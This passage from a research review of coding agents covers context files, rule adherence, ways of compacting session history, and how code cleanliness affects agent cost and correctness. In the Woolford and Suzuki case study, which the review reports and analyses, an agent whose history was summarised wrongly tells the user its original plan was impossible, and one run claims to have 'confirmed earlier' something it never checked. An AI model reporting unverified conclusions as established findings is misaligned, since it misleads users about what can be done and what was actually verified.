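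Kim and colleagues also removed the two tools one at a time. Without the tool for reading code by name, GPT-5 Mini's pass rate fell from 62.0% to 56.8%. Without the tool for editing by name, it fell only to 60.6%, but the cost rose from $102 to $141. Much of the benefit therefore comes from showing the agent whole functions instead of arbitrary stretches of a file, while the editing tool mainly saves money.

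GPT-5's failed edits fell from 0.85 to 0.10 per issue. Kim and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to mismatched or repeated text, but their appendix reports that the logs contained neither error message, so the cause is uncertain.

Names can be ambiguous too. In Althoubi's test, 12.7% of edits that identified a function only by its name modified a different function with the same name, even when the file hadn't changed. Adding the class name, as CODESTRUCT allows, prevents many of these mistakes, but it doesn't help an agent that picks the wrong class. If an agent tries to fix a savings account's payout by replacing `Account.close`, the edit goes through without an error but the payout stays wrong, because `SavingsAccount` has its own `close` method.

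## Do instruction files and long session histories help or harm?

Code is only part of what fills an agent's context window. In the login example, 7,850 tokens of standing instructions, project notes and tool names were in the window before the user typed anything. The agent's record of file reads, searches, edits and test output then added almost 12,000. Parts of that record go out of date during the session, such as the text of a file the agent has since changed.

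Context files are the part of the starting text that a project's developers control. Developers store them in the repository under names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the harness loads them when a session starts. Most contain some mix of a folder guide, build and test commands, and style rules.

### Agents solve about as many tasks without context files

Companies that make coding agents recommend context files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. The repositories in the usual benchmarks don't have them, so the researchers built their own benchmark, CTXBENCH, from 12 lesser-known Python projects that do. Each of its 138 tasks is based on a change that the developers had accepted. Many of those changes came without tests, so a model wrote the task descriptions and tests. The researchers then checked them by hand and loosened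 the tests for 25 tasks.

Four agents tried each task once with no context file, once with a file that a model generated using the agent's recommended command, and once with the developers' own file, which averaged 641 words. They also did the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which had no developers' files. The table shows the pass rates.

| Agent | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, model's file | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, model's file | CTXBENCH, developers' file |
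|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Mini in Codex | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B in Qwen Code | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the model-written files lowered the pass rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on CTXBENCH, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Chance could easily explain all three differences. The developers' files did about 4 points better than the model-written ones, a difference less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.04). The rise in cost is much clearer. Model-written files made tasks 20% more expensive on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and the developers' files added about 19%.

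The files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than once per hundred tasks when it wasn't mentioned. With a context file, they also ran more tests and searched, read and wrote more files. This extra work probably explains most of the added cost, because the files themselves are short (641 words is around 900 tokens) and longer files didn't cost noticeably more than shorter ones. When the researchers deleted the advice on testing from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost on CTXBENCH fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task. It also solved two fewer tasks, which could be chance.

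Most of the model-written files also included an overview of the repository, but the agents took no fewer steps to reach the first file that needed changing than they did without a context file. GPT-5.1 Mini took more, because it kept searching for and rereading the file, which was already in its context window. This fits the search studies, where prebuilt maps of the repository also helped little in most tests.

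Context files look more useful when a project has no other documentation. Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the READMEs, docs folders and example code, then reran three of the agents on CTXBENCH. The model-written files raised the pass rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. That is a small gain for a benchmark of this size, but it suggests that model-written files mostly repeat what an agent would otherwise read elsewhere. The developers had probably written theirs to add to the README. All these projects are in Python, which models know well from training, so a context file might help more with a rare language or unusual tools.

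### Missing knowledge or missing skill?

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, varied how the agent received the information. The tasks came from three Python projects: the package manager pdm, Google's Firebase administration library and a compiler called opshin. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, did 15 tasks, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, did 17. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 288 usable runs.

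| Agent | No context file | Whole AGENTS.md in the prompt | Wiki pages to open when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study could only have detected very large ones. Khatri's simulation found that the study would have detected a true 30-point difference 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. On most tasks, the agent either always passed or always failed, regardless of what it had to read. The result is consistent with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding but makes it little more certain.

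Khatri examined the failures that came close to passing and concludes that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge, so no sentence in an AGENTS.md would have helped. One Firebase task required the program to renew a login credential before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. In an opshin task, the agent found the relevant rule in the code but applied it in the wrong place. To check this explanation, Khatri reran these two tasks 36 times, and the real context files never turned a failing task into a passing one. The explanation rests on a handful of failures in three projects, and Khatri didn't test a file containing a fact that the task needs and the agent can't work out from the code.

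Opshin's context file does mention that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which is hard to see in the code. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per task without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the time per task fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. With only five tasks, the difference could be chance, but it is the kind of benefit one would expect from this information. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to requirements that the README doesn't already cover.

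### When do agents stop following a rule?

A context file may be worth using if a team wants every function to follow a convention that the tests don't check. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured how reliably agents follow such a convention. Each CLAUDE.md file contained one easy rule, to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the rule, the models wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions, so wherever it appeared, the agent was following the file. The study ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript codebases, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often the comment appeared when McMillan varied four features of the files.

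| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule | Top, a quarter of the way down, middle, three quarters, bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Layout | One file, plus an AGENTS.md, plus two more files in subfolders | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| A contradictory rule in AGENTS.md | Absent or present | 64%, 64% |

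None of these features made a detectable difference. For length and contradiction, the data favour "no effect" by at least ten to one. For position and layout, an effect of up to about 6 percentage points is still possible. The task mattered far more, with agents adding the comment to 71% of functions when building a new dashboard page but only 45% when reworking an existing sidebar.

Agents also followed the rule less as a session went on. With each further function, the odds of the comment appearing (the chance that it appears divided by the chance that it doesn't) fell by about 5.6%. At that rate, an agent that starts with a 70% chance of including the comment would have about a 57% chance ten functions later. The decline wasn't steady, and it depended on the task. The odds fell by 4.5% per function in the sidebar task and 17% in the dashboard task, but showed no overall trend when agents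 added a login system.

McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs a new test. The cause is also unclear. It could be context rot, but half of the sessions took 14 turns or fewer, and later functions may differ in kind from earlier ones. For a rule this simple, an automatic check that rejects code without the comment is more dependable than any wording in a context file.

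### Longer runs aren't more successful

The session history also costs money because the harness resends it at every step. Bai and colleagues found that rereading cached text was the largest cost in every phase of Sonnet 4.5's work on SWE-bench Verified.

They also ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks. On average, the most expensive run on a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents opened and edited the same files repeatedly. A rising token count is therefore not a reliable sign of progress, though this doesn't prove that a long record makes an agent fail, because a stuck agent also produces one. Compared with the tasks that every model solved, the 100 tasks that no model solved took GPT-5 fewer than 500,000 extra tokens and Kimi K2 about 2 million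 extra.

### Four ways to shorten the record

Truncation deletes the oldest part of the session history. The harness in *FrogNano* (2026) removes whole turns (a message from the model, its tool calls and their results), so no result is left without the call that produced it.

Masking replaces each old tool output with a short note that some lines are missing, but keeps the agent's reasoning and actions.

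In summarising, a model rewrites the older turns of a session as a short text. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists this as the default in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. *ChainSWE* (2026) prints the instructions for one summariser, which has to include the goal, the relevant files, the edits so far and the next steps, with exact file paths, function names and error messages.

Using a subagent keeps material out of the main agent's session history. The main agent gives a job, such as finding a file, to a second agent with its own context window and gets back only the answer. In the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, Claude Code could delegate such jobs to the smaller model Haiku 4.5.

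In the login example, the agent reads `tokens.ts` early in the session. Each method leaves something different in its window later on.

| Method | What remains of `tokens.ts` |
|---|---|
| Truncation | Nothing |
| Masking | The request to open the file, and a note in place of its text |
| Summarising | Perhaps a sentence such as "`rotate` cancels the old credential too early" |
| Subagent | The subagent's answer, since the file's text never entered the main window |

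There is less controlled evidence on subagents than on masking and summarising. The specialist agents that Fattha and colleagues tried used more tokens without improving the search.

### Masking against summarising

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking and summarising in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. The masking version hid tool output more than ten turns old. Masking had a lot to remove, because tool output made up about 84% of an average turn in trial runs. The summarising version waited until 31 turns had built up, then summarised the first 21 and kept the last ten in full. Each new summary also absorbed the previous one, which kept the record within a fixed size, whereas a masked record keeps growing, though more slowly than a full one.

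| Model | Solved, full record | Solved, masked | Solved, summarised | Cost per task, full record | Cost, masked | Cost, summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
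| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Masking and summaries each cut the cost by 42% to 57% in four of the five set-ups, and masking was usually slightly cheaper. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that the methods save money without significantly reducing performance. In their table, however, Gemini with reasoning solved significantly fewer tasks with either method, and lost 9 points with summaries.

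Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries raised the cost by up to 7%. On a subset of 50 tasks, the cheapest approach was to mask from the start and summarise only after 43 older turns had built up. This cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone.

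The right settings depend on the harness. Hiding output after ten turns worked in SWE-agent but did badly in OpenHands, which needed a window of 58 turns to match summarising. The models tested are also old. In a newer but very small test in *RevengeBench* (2026), GPT-5 had to reconstruct game-playing programs from their behaviour. Shortening old results cut costs by 11% to 22% with no loss of quality.

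### What summaries lose

*KVMem* (2026) gives a general reason why summaries are risky. Two different sessions can produce the same summary, so if a later step depends on a detail that differs between them, the summary won't contain it, just as the summary of `close` left out the size of the bonus.

SWE-bench is a lenient test of this because the user makes one request and the harness keeps its full text. In real sessions, users add conditions along the way. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines 44 sessions in which users stated 269 such conditions before the session was summarised. A model judged that the summaries dropped 19% of them, and a second judge put the loss at 24.5%. The summaries rarely lost requirements for what to build, but they lost about 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

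Instruction files can partly protect against this. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads the main CLAUDE.md from disk after it summarises a session. It reloads instruction files in subfolders only when it next touches a matching file, so a rule that must always apply belongs in the main file.

### A plan that disappeared

A summary can also change what an agent is trying to do. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied a session in Pi, a terminal-based coding harness. The user had complained that text copied from Pi contained stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that an extension could intercept Pi's copy function and decided to build one. Before it started writing the extension, its context window filled up and the harness shortened the session history. The agent then built a workaround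 and told the user that the original idea was impossible.

The researchers restarted the session from that moment many times, varying how the harness shortened the record, and counted how many times the agent still built the original solution.

| Model | What the agent had after the restart | Kept to its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | The full record | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Masked record, with a tool to look up the original | 24 of 35 |
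| Qwen3.8-27B | The same, but without access to its earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi's standard summary | 13 of 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Masked record, without access to earlier reasoning | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Pi's standard summary | 0 of 20 |

The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which Pi doesn't show to the summariser. In 26 of its 35 summaries, Qwen wrote without qualification that intercepting the copy function was impossible. Some agents then treated this as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no way to do it. The masked record kept everything the agent had written outside its reasoning, including a sentence about checking how extensions connect to the interface. In many runs, that was enough for the agent to work out its plan again.

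The researchers picked this single case because shortening the record had gone wrong there, so it can't show how often plans get lost. Woolford also designed the masking method that did best. But the researchers registered their predictions in advance, and the models that scored the runs didn't know which method each run used. The result is also compatible with the near-tie in Lindenbauer and colleagues' tests, where the goal was always in view and any mistake affected only one short bug fix.

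The plan was vulnerable because it existed only in the session's record. If the agent had written the plan to a file in the repository, it could have reread the file afterwards, whichever method the harness used.

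## Does cleaner, more modular code make models more reliable?

Instead of shortening or rearranging code for each prompt, a team can change the codebase itself. Developers who use AI tools disagree about how.

*Keep Files Small*, from the programmer Edward Yang's AI Blindspots, gives practical reasons for small files. A few large files can fill the context window if a retrieval tool fetches only whole files, and the code editor Cursor struggled to apply a model's changes to large files. Yang warns that Claude Sonnet 3.7 has trouble modifying all of a 128-kilobyte file (about 33,000 tokens). That model is several generations old, and current agents usually edit a few lines or one function at a time.

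In *Source Files*, the programmer Dave Thomas (pragdave) recommends starting with everything in one file, where code is easier to move and rename while the design is still changing. He splits the file once it is stable or another module needs part of it. His advice is for human programmers, but Tessl makes a similar case for agents. If two pieces of code always change together and make sense only together, an agent may read one and miss the other when they are in separate files.

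*AI-friendly code design* (2025), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends what programmers have long considered good design, including expressive names, modules that limit how far a change spreads, and no duplicated logic. Thomas (pragdave) arrived at a similar list after asking Claude to design and run two days of experiments. *Clean Code is Good For AIs, Too* lists functions of about four lines, modules of up to 700 lines, little coupling and descriptive names. The post gives no scores, so readers can't judge how much each rule helped.

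The advice conflicts less than it seems, because the sources differ mainly on when to split a file. Thomas does split files eventually, and Tessl puts the limit for a single file at a few hundred lines, which Yang would probably accept. Tessl adds that each half should make sense on its own.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that enforces such rules automatically. The team's checks limit file size and allow code to depend on other code in only one direction, through a fixed series of layers. Codex wrote all of the product's roughly one million lines. The team had no version without the rules to compare it with, so its experience can't show how much the rules helped.

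### Splitting one very large file

*The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026) reports a Thoughtworks developer's before-and-after comparison of refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. The test used an application written by agents, whose code for reading and writing data had grown into one Rust file of 17,155 lines. Claude refactored the file in 15 steps. After each step, a fresh agent got the same prompt to add a feature that lets users watch an item, and its change was discarded before the next step.

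| Stage | Lines in total | Lines in the largest file | Input tokens for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17,155 | 17,155 | 159,564 |
| After step 6, repeated code removed | 16,469 | 16,469 | 171,251 |
| After step 8, some code moved to new files | 16,508 | 13,845 | 132,558 |
| After step 12, more code moved | 16,550 | 9,269 | 104,080 |
| After step 14, more code moved | 16,553 | 7,225 | 107,205 |
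| After step 15, database functions split up | 16,608 | 3,695 | 27,360 |

Removing repetition shortened the code by 4% but saved no tokens. Moving code into separate files left its total length almost unchanged, but by the end the agent read 83% less. Splitting code only helps if the agent can tell which of the new files it needs, and the developer's reading of the agent's logs suggests that it could.

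This is one application and one simple task, and the developer seems to have measured each stage no more than once. Three pairs of neighbouring steps have identical results, down to the second. The token counts are the number of characters the agent reported divided by four, and they probably don't include the session history each time it was resent. The time per change rose from 342 seconds at the start to 454 at the end. The refactoring took up to five million tokens, so by these counts it would take at most about 38 similar changes to save as many tokens as it used. The article doesn't report whether the new feature worked at any stage, so it is evidence about token use and time, not reliability.

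There is little direct evidence on how splitting code into files affects correctness. In *RHO* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 wrote robot-control programs and succeeded 70.0% of the time when it started from a repository with several files, compared with 63.9% when it started from a single, nearly empty file. But the repository also gave the agent more to build on, and that run cost $2,821, compared with $1,665 for the single-file run. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) found that the success rate on changes to open-source projects first rose and then fell as files and functions got longer. The researchers suspect that very short files give the model too little information. Long files may also require harder changes.

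### Two versions of the same program

Trivedi and Schmitt built pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in cleanliness, to separate the state of the code from the difficulty of the work. Both work at SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, a tool that checks code against a set of rules without running it. They counted code as cleaner if SonarQube found fewer rule violations.

They made three of the six pairs by degrading clean code. One agent got the project to build and pass its tests, a second described the folders worth degrading, and a third added problems to them. The third agent duplicated logic, moved helper functions into the code that called them, added dead code and occasionally merged several modules into one file. After each round it ran the tests and rejected any change that broke them. The aim was to produce code that a team without code review might plausibly have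 written.

For the other three pairs, an agent cleaned up an existing project by working through SonarQube's list of issues. It deleted commented-out code and branches that could never run, and split some very long methods into named helpers.

Each pair of numbers in the table lists the cleaner version first. Cognitive complexity is a SonarQube score that rises with the number of branches and loops and with how deeply they are nested.

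| Repository | How the second version arose | Issues per 1,000 lines | Complexity per 1,000 lines | Change in pass rate on cleaner code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sonar-sca | Degraded | 0.7 / 20.7 | 30.6 / 56.5 | +1.5 points |
| sonar-caas-poc | Degraded | 0.6 / 27.2 | 179.8 / 218.9 | −3.3 points |
| sonarcloud-codedatalake | Degraded | 4.4 / 34.4 | 34.0 / 216.5 | +1.3 points |
| commons-bcel | Cleaned | 12.6 / 49.5 | 102.8 / 108.3 | −6.5 points |
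| genie | Cleaned | 1.3 / 10.8 | 22.2 / 23.5 | −3.7 points |
| ckan | Cleaned | 7.5 / 27.5 | 69.3 / 76.5 | +5.0 points |

The cleaning removed most of the issues but only 5% to 9% of the complexity, so those three pairs mainly test tidiness. The degraded pairs come closer to testing structure, and they use SonarSource's private code, which the model can't have seen in training.

### Tasks that lead through the messy parts

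Messy code can't affect an agent that never opens it, so Trivedi and Schmitt wrote 33 tasks. Apart from a control group, these lead the agent through the places where the two versions differ most. The task descriptions cover what the program should do without naming files or functions, so the agent has to find the code itself. Hidden tests check the result from outside the program, for example through a web address or the command line. The researchers also wrote their own solution to each task, which had to pass the tests in both versions, while the unchanged repository had to fail them.

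Of the 33 tasks, 13 involve one very complex method or class, and 14 need changes in two or more modules. The other six are controls, simple jobs in places where the two versions are identical. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did every task ten times in each version, for 660 runs in total.

### Similar pass rates, fewer tokens

The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. Which version scored higher varied by repository.

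Cleaner code did reduce the agent's work. Across all tasks, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited, which Trivedi and Schmitt interpret as less doubt about its earlier edits. The table compares the cleaner and messier versions in each group.

| Tasks | Pass rate | Input tokens | Files read | Returns to edited files |
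|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complex region (13) | +0.1 points | +1.8% | +11.2% | −20.2% |
| Several modules (14) | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −0.6% | −50.8% |
| Controls (6) | 0.0 points | +3.8% | +2.0% | −75.0% |

Most of the saving came from tasks that cross module boundaries. On these tasks, the agent opened about as many files in both versions, but in the cleaner one it usually made its edit and moved on. In the complex regions, the cleaner version spread its logic over more, smaller functions, so the agent opened more files to follow it, which cancelled out the benefit of simpler code.

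The controls had the same code in both versions, yet their input tokens differed by 3.8%, so the 1.8% rise in the complex regions could easily be chance. (The 75% drop in returns among the controls comes from three rereads on a single task.) The results behind the 7.1% figure varied by task. Leaving out the controls, the cleaner version used fewer input tokens on 16 tasks and more on 11. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 44% of the time. The differences ranged from 47% fewer tokens to 44% more, with a median of 4.5% fewer. The overall figure is larger than the median partly because Trivedi and Schmitt added up the tokens of all tasks before comparing, which gives more weight to tasks that use more tokens.

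The drop in returns to edited files is more convincing, since it appeared in all six repositories, ranging from 7% to 69%.

### Replacing a long method or adding to it

Two tasks show why the same kind of cleaning can help in one place but not another. The first comes from BCEL, a library that analyses compiled Java programs and can print their numbered instructions in readable form. The agent had to annotate each instruction with the number of values it adds to or removes from the program's working memory.

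In the messier version, two methods each handle every instruction in a switch statement hundreds of lines long. In the cleaner version, each method is a few dozen lines and passes the work to about ten named helpers. Simplified and written in Python, the difference looks like this:

```python
# messier version
def describe(instruction):
    if instruction.kind == "jump":
        ...  # many lines
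    elif instruction.kind == "call":
        ...  # many lines
    # and so on, for hundreds of lines

# cleaner version
def describe(instruction):
    if instruction.kind == "jump":
        return describe_jump(instruction)
    if instruction.kind == "call":
        return describe_call(instruction)
    # and so on, for a few dozen lines
```

On the cleaner version, the agent used 35% fewer input tokens, opened 25% fewer files, edited 31% fewer lines and took 32% fewer turns. The files weren't shorter, and one was longer. Trivedi and Schmitt attribute the reductions to the helpers' names, which let the agent use `grep` to go straight to the right lines. That fits Le and colleagues' finding that models rely heavily on names.

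The second task comes from Genie, a service that runs computing jobs on clusters of machines. The agent had to add a limit on how many jobs a cluster can run at once. The cleaning had added helper functions around the code that launches jobs but left that code unchanged. This gave the agent more functions to read without making the right place to edit easier to find. The agent used 8% more input tokens.

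The Genie result is weak evidence. Across ten identical runs of a typical task, the highest input token count was about 2.5 times the lowest, and Trivedi and Schmitt warn that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise. A 35% difference is harder to explain as noise, but they chose both tasks as illustrations after seeing the results.

Across all the BCEL tasks, the agent wrote 16.9% fewer output tokens on the cleaner version of the code, but its pass rate was 6.5 points lower.

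### Did comments cause the difference?

Making the pairs also changed the comments in the code. The cleaner version of sonar-caas-poc had about 8,200 more comment lines than the messier one, because the agent that degraded the code had deleted many explanations. A comment can point an agent to the right file or just add text to read, so the comments could have produced or hidden a difference in the results.

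To check, Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments in four of the pairs and ran each task five more times per version.

| Repository | Input tokens on cleaner code, original comments | Input tokens on cleaner code, matched comments |
|---|---|---|
| sonar-caas-poc | +1.2% | −18.0% |
| sonar-sca | +1.3% | −8.5% |
| sonarcloud-codedatalake | −29.0% | −30.6% |
| genie | +5.2% | +3.0% |

Results for the two pairs with the biggest gap in comments shifted in favour of the cleaner code once the gap was removed. Part of the 18% saving came from the cleaner files getting shorter, but the saving was still 13% after adjusting for the length of the files the agent read. The saving therefore doesn't come from the cleaner code having fewer comments. Because Trivedi and Schmitt did much of the matching by hand and the runs vary so much, they don't conclude that their main result understates the benefit.

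Cleaner code reduced the agent's token use most in sonarcloud-codedatalake, where the messier version had more than six times the complexity of the cleaner one. This was also the only pair in which the cleaner version had more lines of code, so the reduction wasn't due to a smaller project.

### Rewriting code without running it

CodeScene, a competing vendor, found a benefit in correctness. It sells CodeHealth, which scores each file from 1 to 10 and gives lower scores to files with problems such as deep nesting, long conditions or functions with too many arguments. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Borg, Tornhill and colleagues tested whether models make fewer mistakes when they rewrite code that already scores higher.

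The researchers took 5,000 Python solutions to competition problems, each 60 to 120 lines long and with at least one issue that CodeHealth detects. Half had a CodeHealth score of 9 or higher, which CodeScene calls healthy. The researchers asked each model to make the programs cleaner and easier to maintain without changing what they do, and counted a program as broken if it no longer passed its tests. Five open models rewrote all 5,000 programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 1,000 of them, once as a plain model and once in Claude Code.

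| Model | Broken, healthy code | Broken, less healthy code | Lower risk on healthy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Small | 54% | 63% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% | 25% |
| GLM-4 32B | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 47% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% | 17% (could be chance) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 4% | 5% | 27% (could be chance) |

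For the open models, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. For Sonnet 4.5, the data are consistent with anything from a 39% lower risk on healthy code to a 12% higher risk, so they neither show nor rule out a benefit.

Claude Code's low break rate is partly due to how little it changed. Among the programs it rewrote without breaking, the CodeHealth score stayed the same in 69% of the healthy ones and 61% of the less healthy ones, because it often only renamed variables and tidied the formatting. Borg and colleagues had switched off its command-line access, so it couldn't run the programs to check its work.

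Even for the open models, the score only weakly indicates whether any single program will end up broken. Borg and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the CodeHealth score, the program's length and how predictable its text was to the model. Given one broken and one intact program, the predictor picked out the broken one 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. CodeHealth was the most useful of the three inputs, but the researchers had limited the programs to a narrow range of lengths, which reduced how much length could contribute.

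The healthy and less healthy programs were also different programs. People tend to write more nested code for difficult problems, and a model may break that code because of the difficulty rather than the nesting. Trivedi and Schmitt avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the same program.

### Writing tests and reviewing changes

The CodeScene researchers then studied test generation, in more languages. In *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder 30B write tests in a single shot for about 24,600 competition programs in Python, Java and C++. Their measures included coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, and the mutation score, which is based on how many small bugs planted by a tool the tests catch.

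Coverage was almost uncorrelated with CodeHealth, at 0.01 to 0.15. The mutation score correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.18 for Python, 0.21 for Java and 0.34 for C++. In Java, the median test suite caught 35% of the planted bugs in the least healthy files and 95% in the healthiest. However, Wirdemann and colleagues could calculate a mutation score only when the tests ran and passed on the original program. In Python that left 251 of 5,000 files, and the correlation was no longer significant after they allowed for file length.

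The least healthy Java and C++ files also took about 45% more tokens to read than the healthiest. Less healthy files used more tokens than healthier files with the same number of lines, so line count alone doesn't explain the difference. In C++, most of the difference disappeared between files with the same number of characters, which suggests that the less healthy files had longer lines.

The most realistic CodeScene study, *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026), covers the review of 465 changes that agents had proposed to 246 public repositories. Four agents reviewed each change and a fifth fixed the problems they found, and the researchers repeated this with three models. Each extra CodeHealth point was associated with 3.5% fewer tokens for Claude Sonnet 5, 4.8% for a Qwen model and 6.1% for a DeepSeek model. That works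 out to 22% to 35% fewer tokens for a typical healthy change (9.7 points) than for a typical unhealthy one (2.8 points).

Healthier code didn't come with smaller changes, so the number of lines changed doesn't explain the saving. But the link between code health and the saving disappeared when Gullstrand Heander and colleagues controlled for file size. They think healthier code produces the saving because it sits in smaller files. The result could also mean that file size matters and the rest of the code health score adds little. The Thoughtworks experiment fits either explanation, since most of its saving came when the big file was split. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues didn't check whether the reviews were correct.

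### Why the studies disagree about correctness

SonarSource found no difference in correctness, while CodeScene found a difference of 15% to 31% for five models. The studies differed in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

The first is testing. The models in CodeScene's study rewrote a program without finding out whether it still worked. The agent in SonarSource's study could build the project and run its tests, so messy code may have led it to take extra steps rather than give a wrong answer, as in the earlier comparisons of agents with single-shot models. This fits the finding that the agent used fewer tokens and returned to edited files less often when the code was cleaner.

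The two studies also counted different failures. Borg and colleagues counted programs that stopped working. Trivedi and Schmitt checked whether a new feature worked, but didn't rerun the project's other tests to see whether the agent had broken something else. If messy code mainly makes agents break existing behaviour, their score would miss much of the damage.

There was also little room for improvement, because the agent failed only 7.9% of the hidden tests on the messier code. If clean code cut failures by 15% to 30%, as it did for the open models, the pass rate would rise by only 1.2 to 2.4 points. Pass rates on single repositories moved by up to 6.5 points in either direction, so a gain that small could easily go unnoticed.

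Stronger models may also depend less on clean code. *Triage* (Madeyski, 2026) proposes sending tasks on healthy code to cheaper models, assuming that mid-range models benefit from clean code and the strongest ones don't. Madeyski hasn't yet tested the proposal. The CodeScene results for Sonnet 4.5 are too uncertain to settle whether this assumption holds, and Trivedi and Schmitt's attempt to test a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, failed because it solved too few tasks.

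SonarSource and CodeScene both have a commercial interest in their results, which is a reason for caution. Each sells the tool that defined "clean" or "healthy" code in its own research, and each would benefit if customers believed that AI makes such tools more necessary. SonarSource's finding that the pass rate didn't change is easier to trust because it doesn't help the company's sales.

If a team's agents can run tests, the likely benefit of cleaning up its code is a lower bill. The messiest files need the most careful checking when a tool rewrites code with a small model and no tests.

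### What the scores leave out

Code that behaves the same can still be harder to build on, for reasons that standard quality measures don't capture. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave agents a follow-up task that built on two working versions of the same code, one written by a person and one by an agent. Success rates differed by up to 13.1 points. Standard measures such as complexity mostly didn't explain the gap, while small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors explained more of it.

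Neither SonarSource nor CodeScene tested how the parts of a system fit together. The two versions in each SonarSource pair share an architecture, and the programs in the CodeScene study by Borg and colleagues were single short files. Neither study therefore fills the gaps in the evidence on inheritance, overloaded operators and file boundaries. CodeHealth also scores one file at a time, so it can't detect problems that exist only between files.

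The four files in the savings account example have short, clearly named functions, so they would probably score well despite the hidden links between the files.

Trivedi and Schmitt also gave the agent a fresh copy of the repository for each task, so small savings could not build up across tasks and the agent's own changes could not make the code worse for later ones. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, is designed to measure that kind of decline.

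## What happens when models organise the code themselves?

Most of the comparisons so far used code that people wrote, or that agents cleaned up or degraded on researchers' instructions. But agents now write whole programs and then extend them, so they have to work within layouts they chose themselves.

### Modular examples in the prompt

Early research tested whether models write better code when shown modular code. Prompts often include a few solved problems as examples, and Jain and colleagues reported in 2024 that models wrote more correct programs when these examples were divided into functions. They made the modular examples by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite existing solutions. Rewriting can change much more than the number of functions, so the improvement may have come from other changes.

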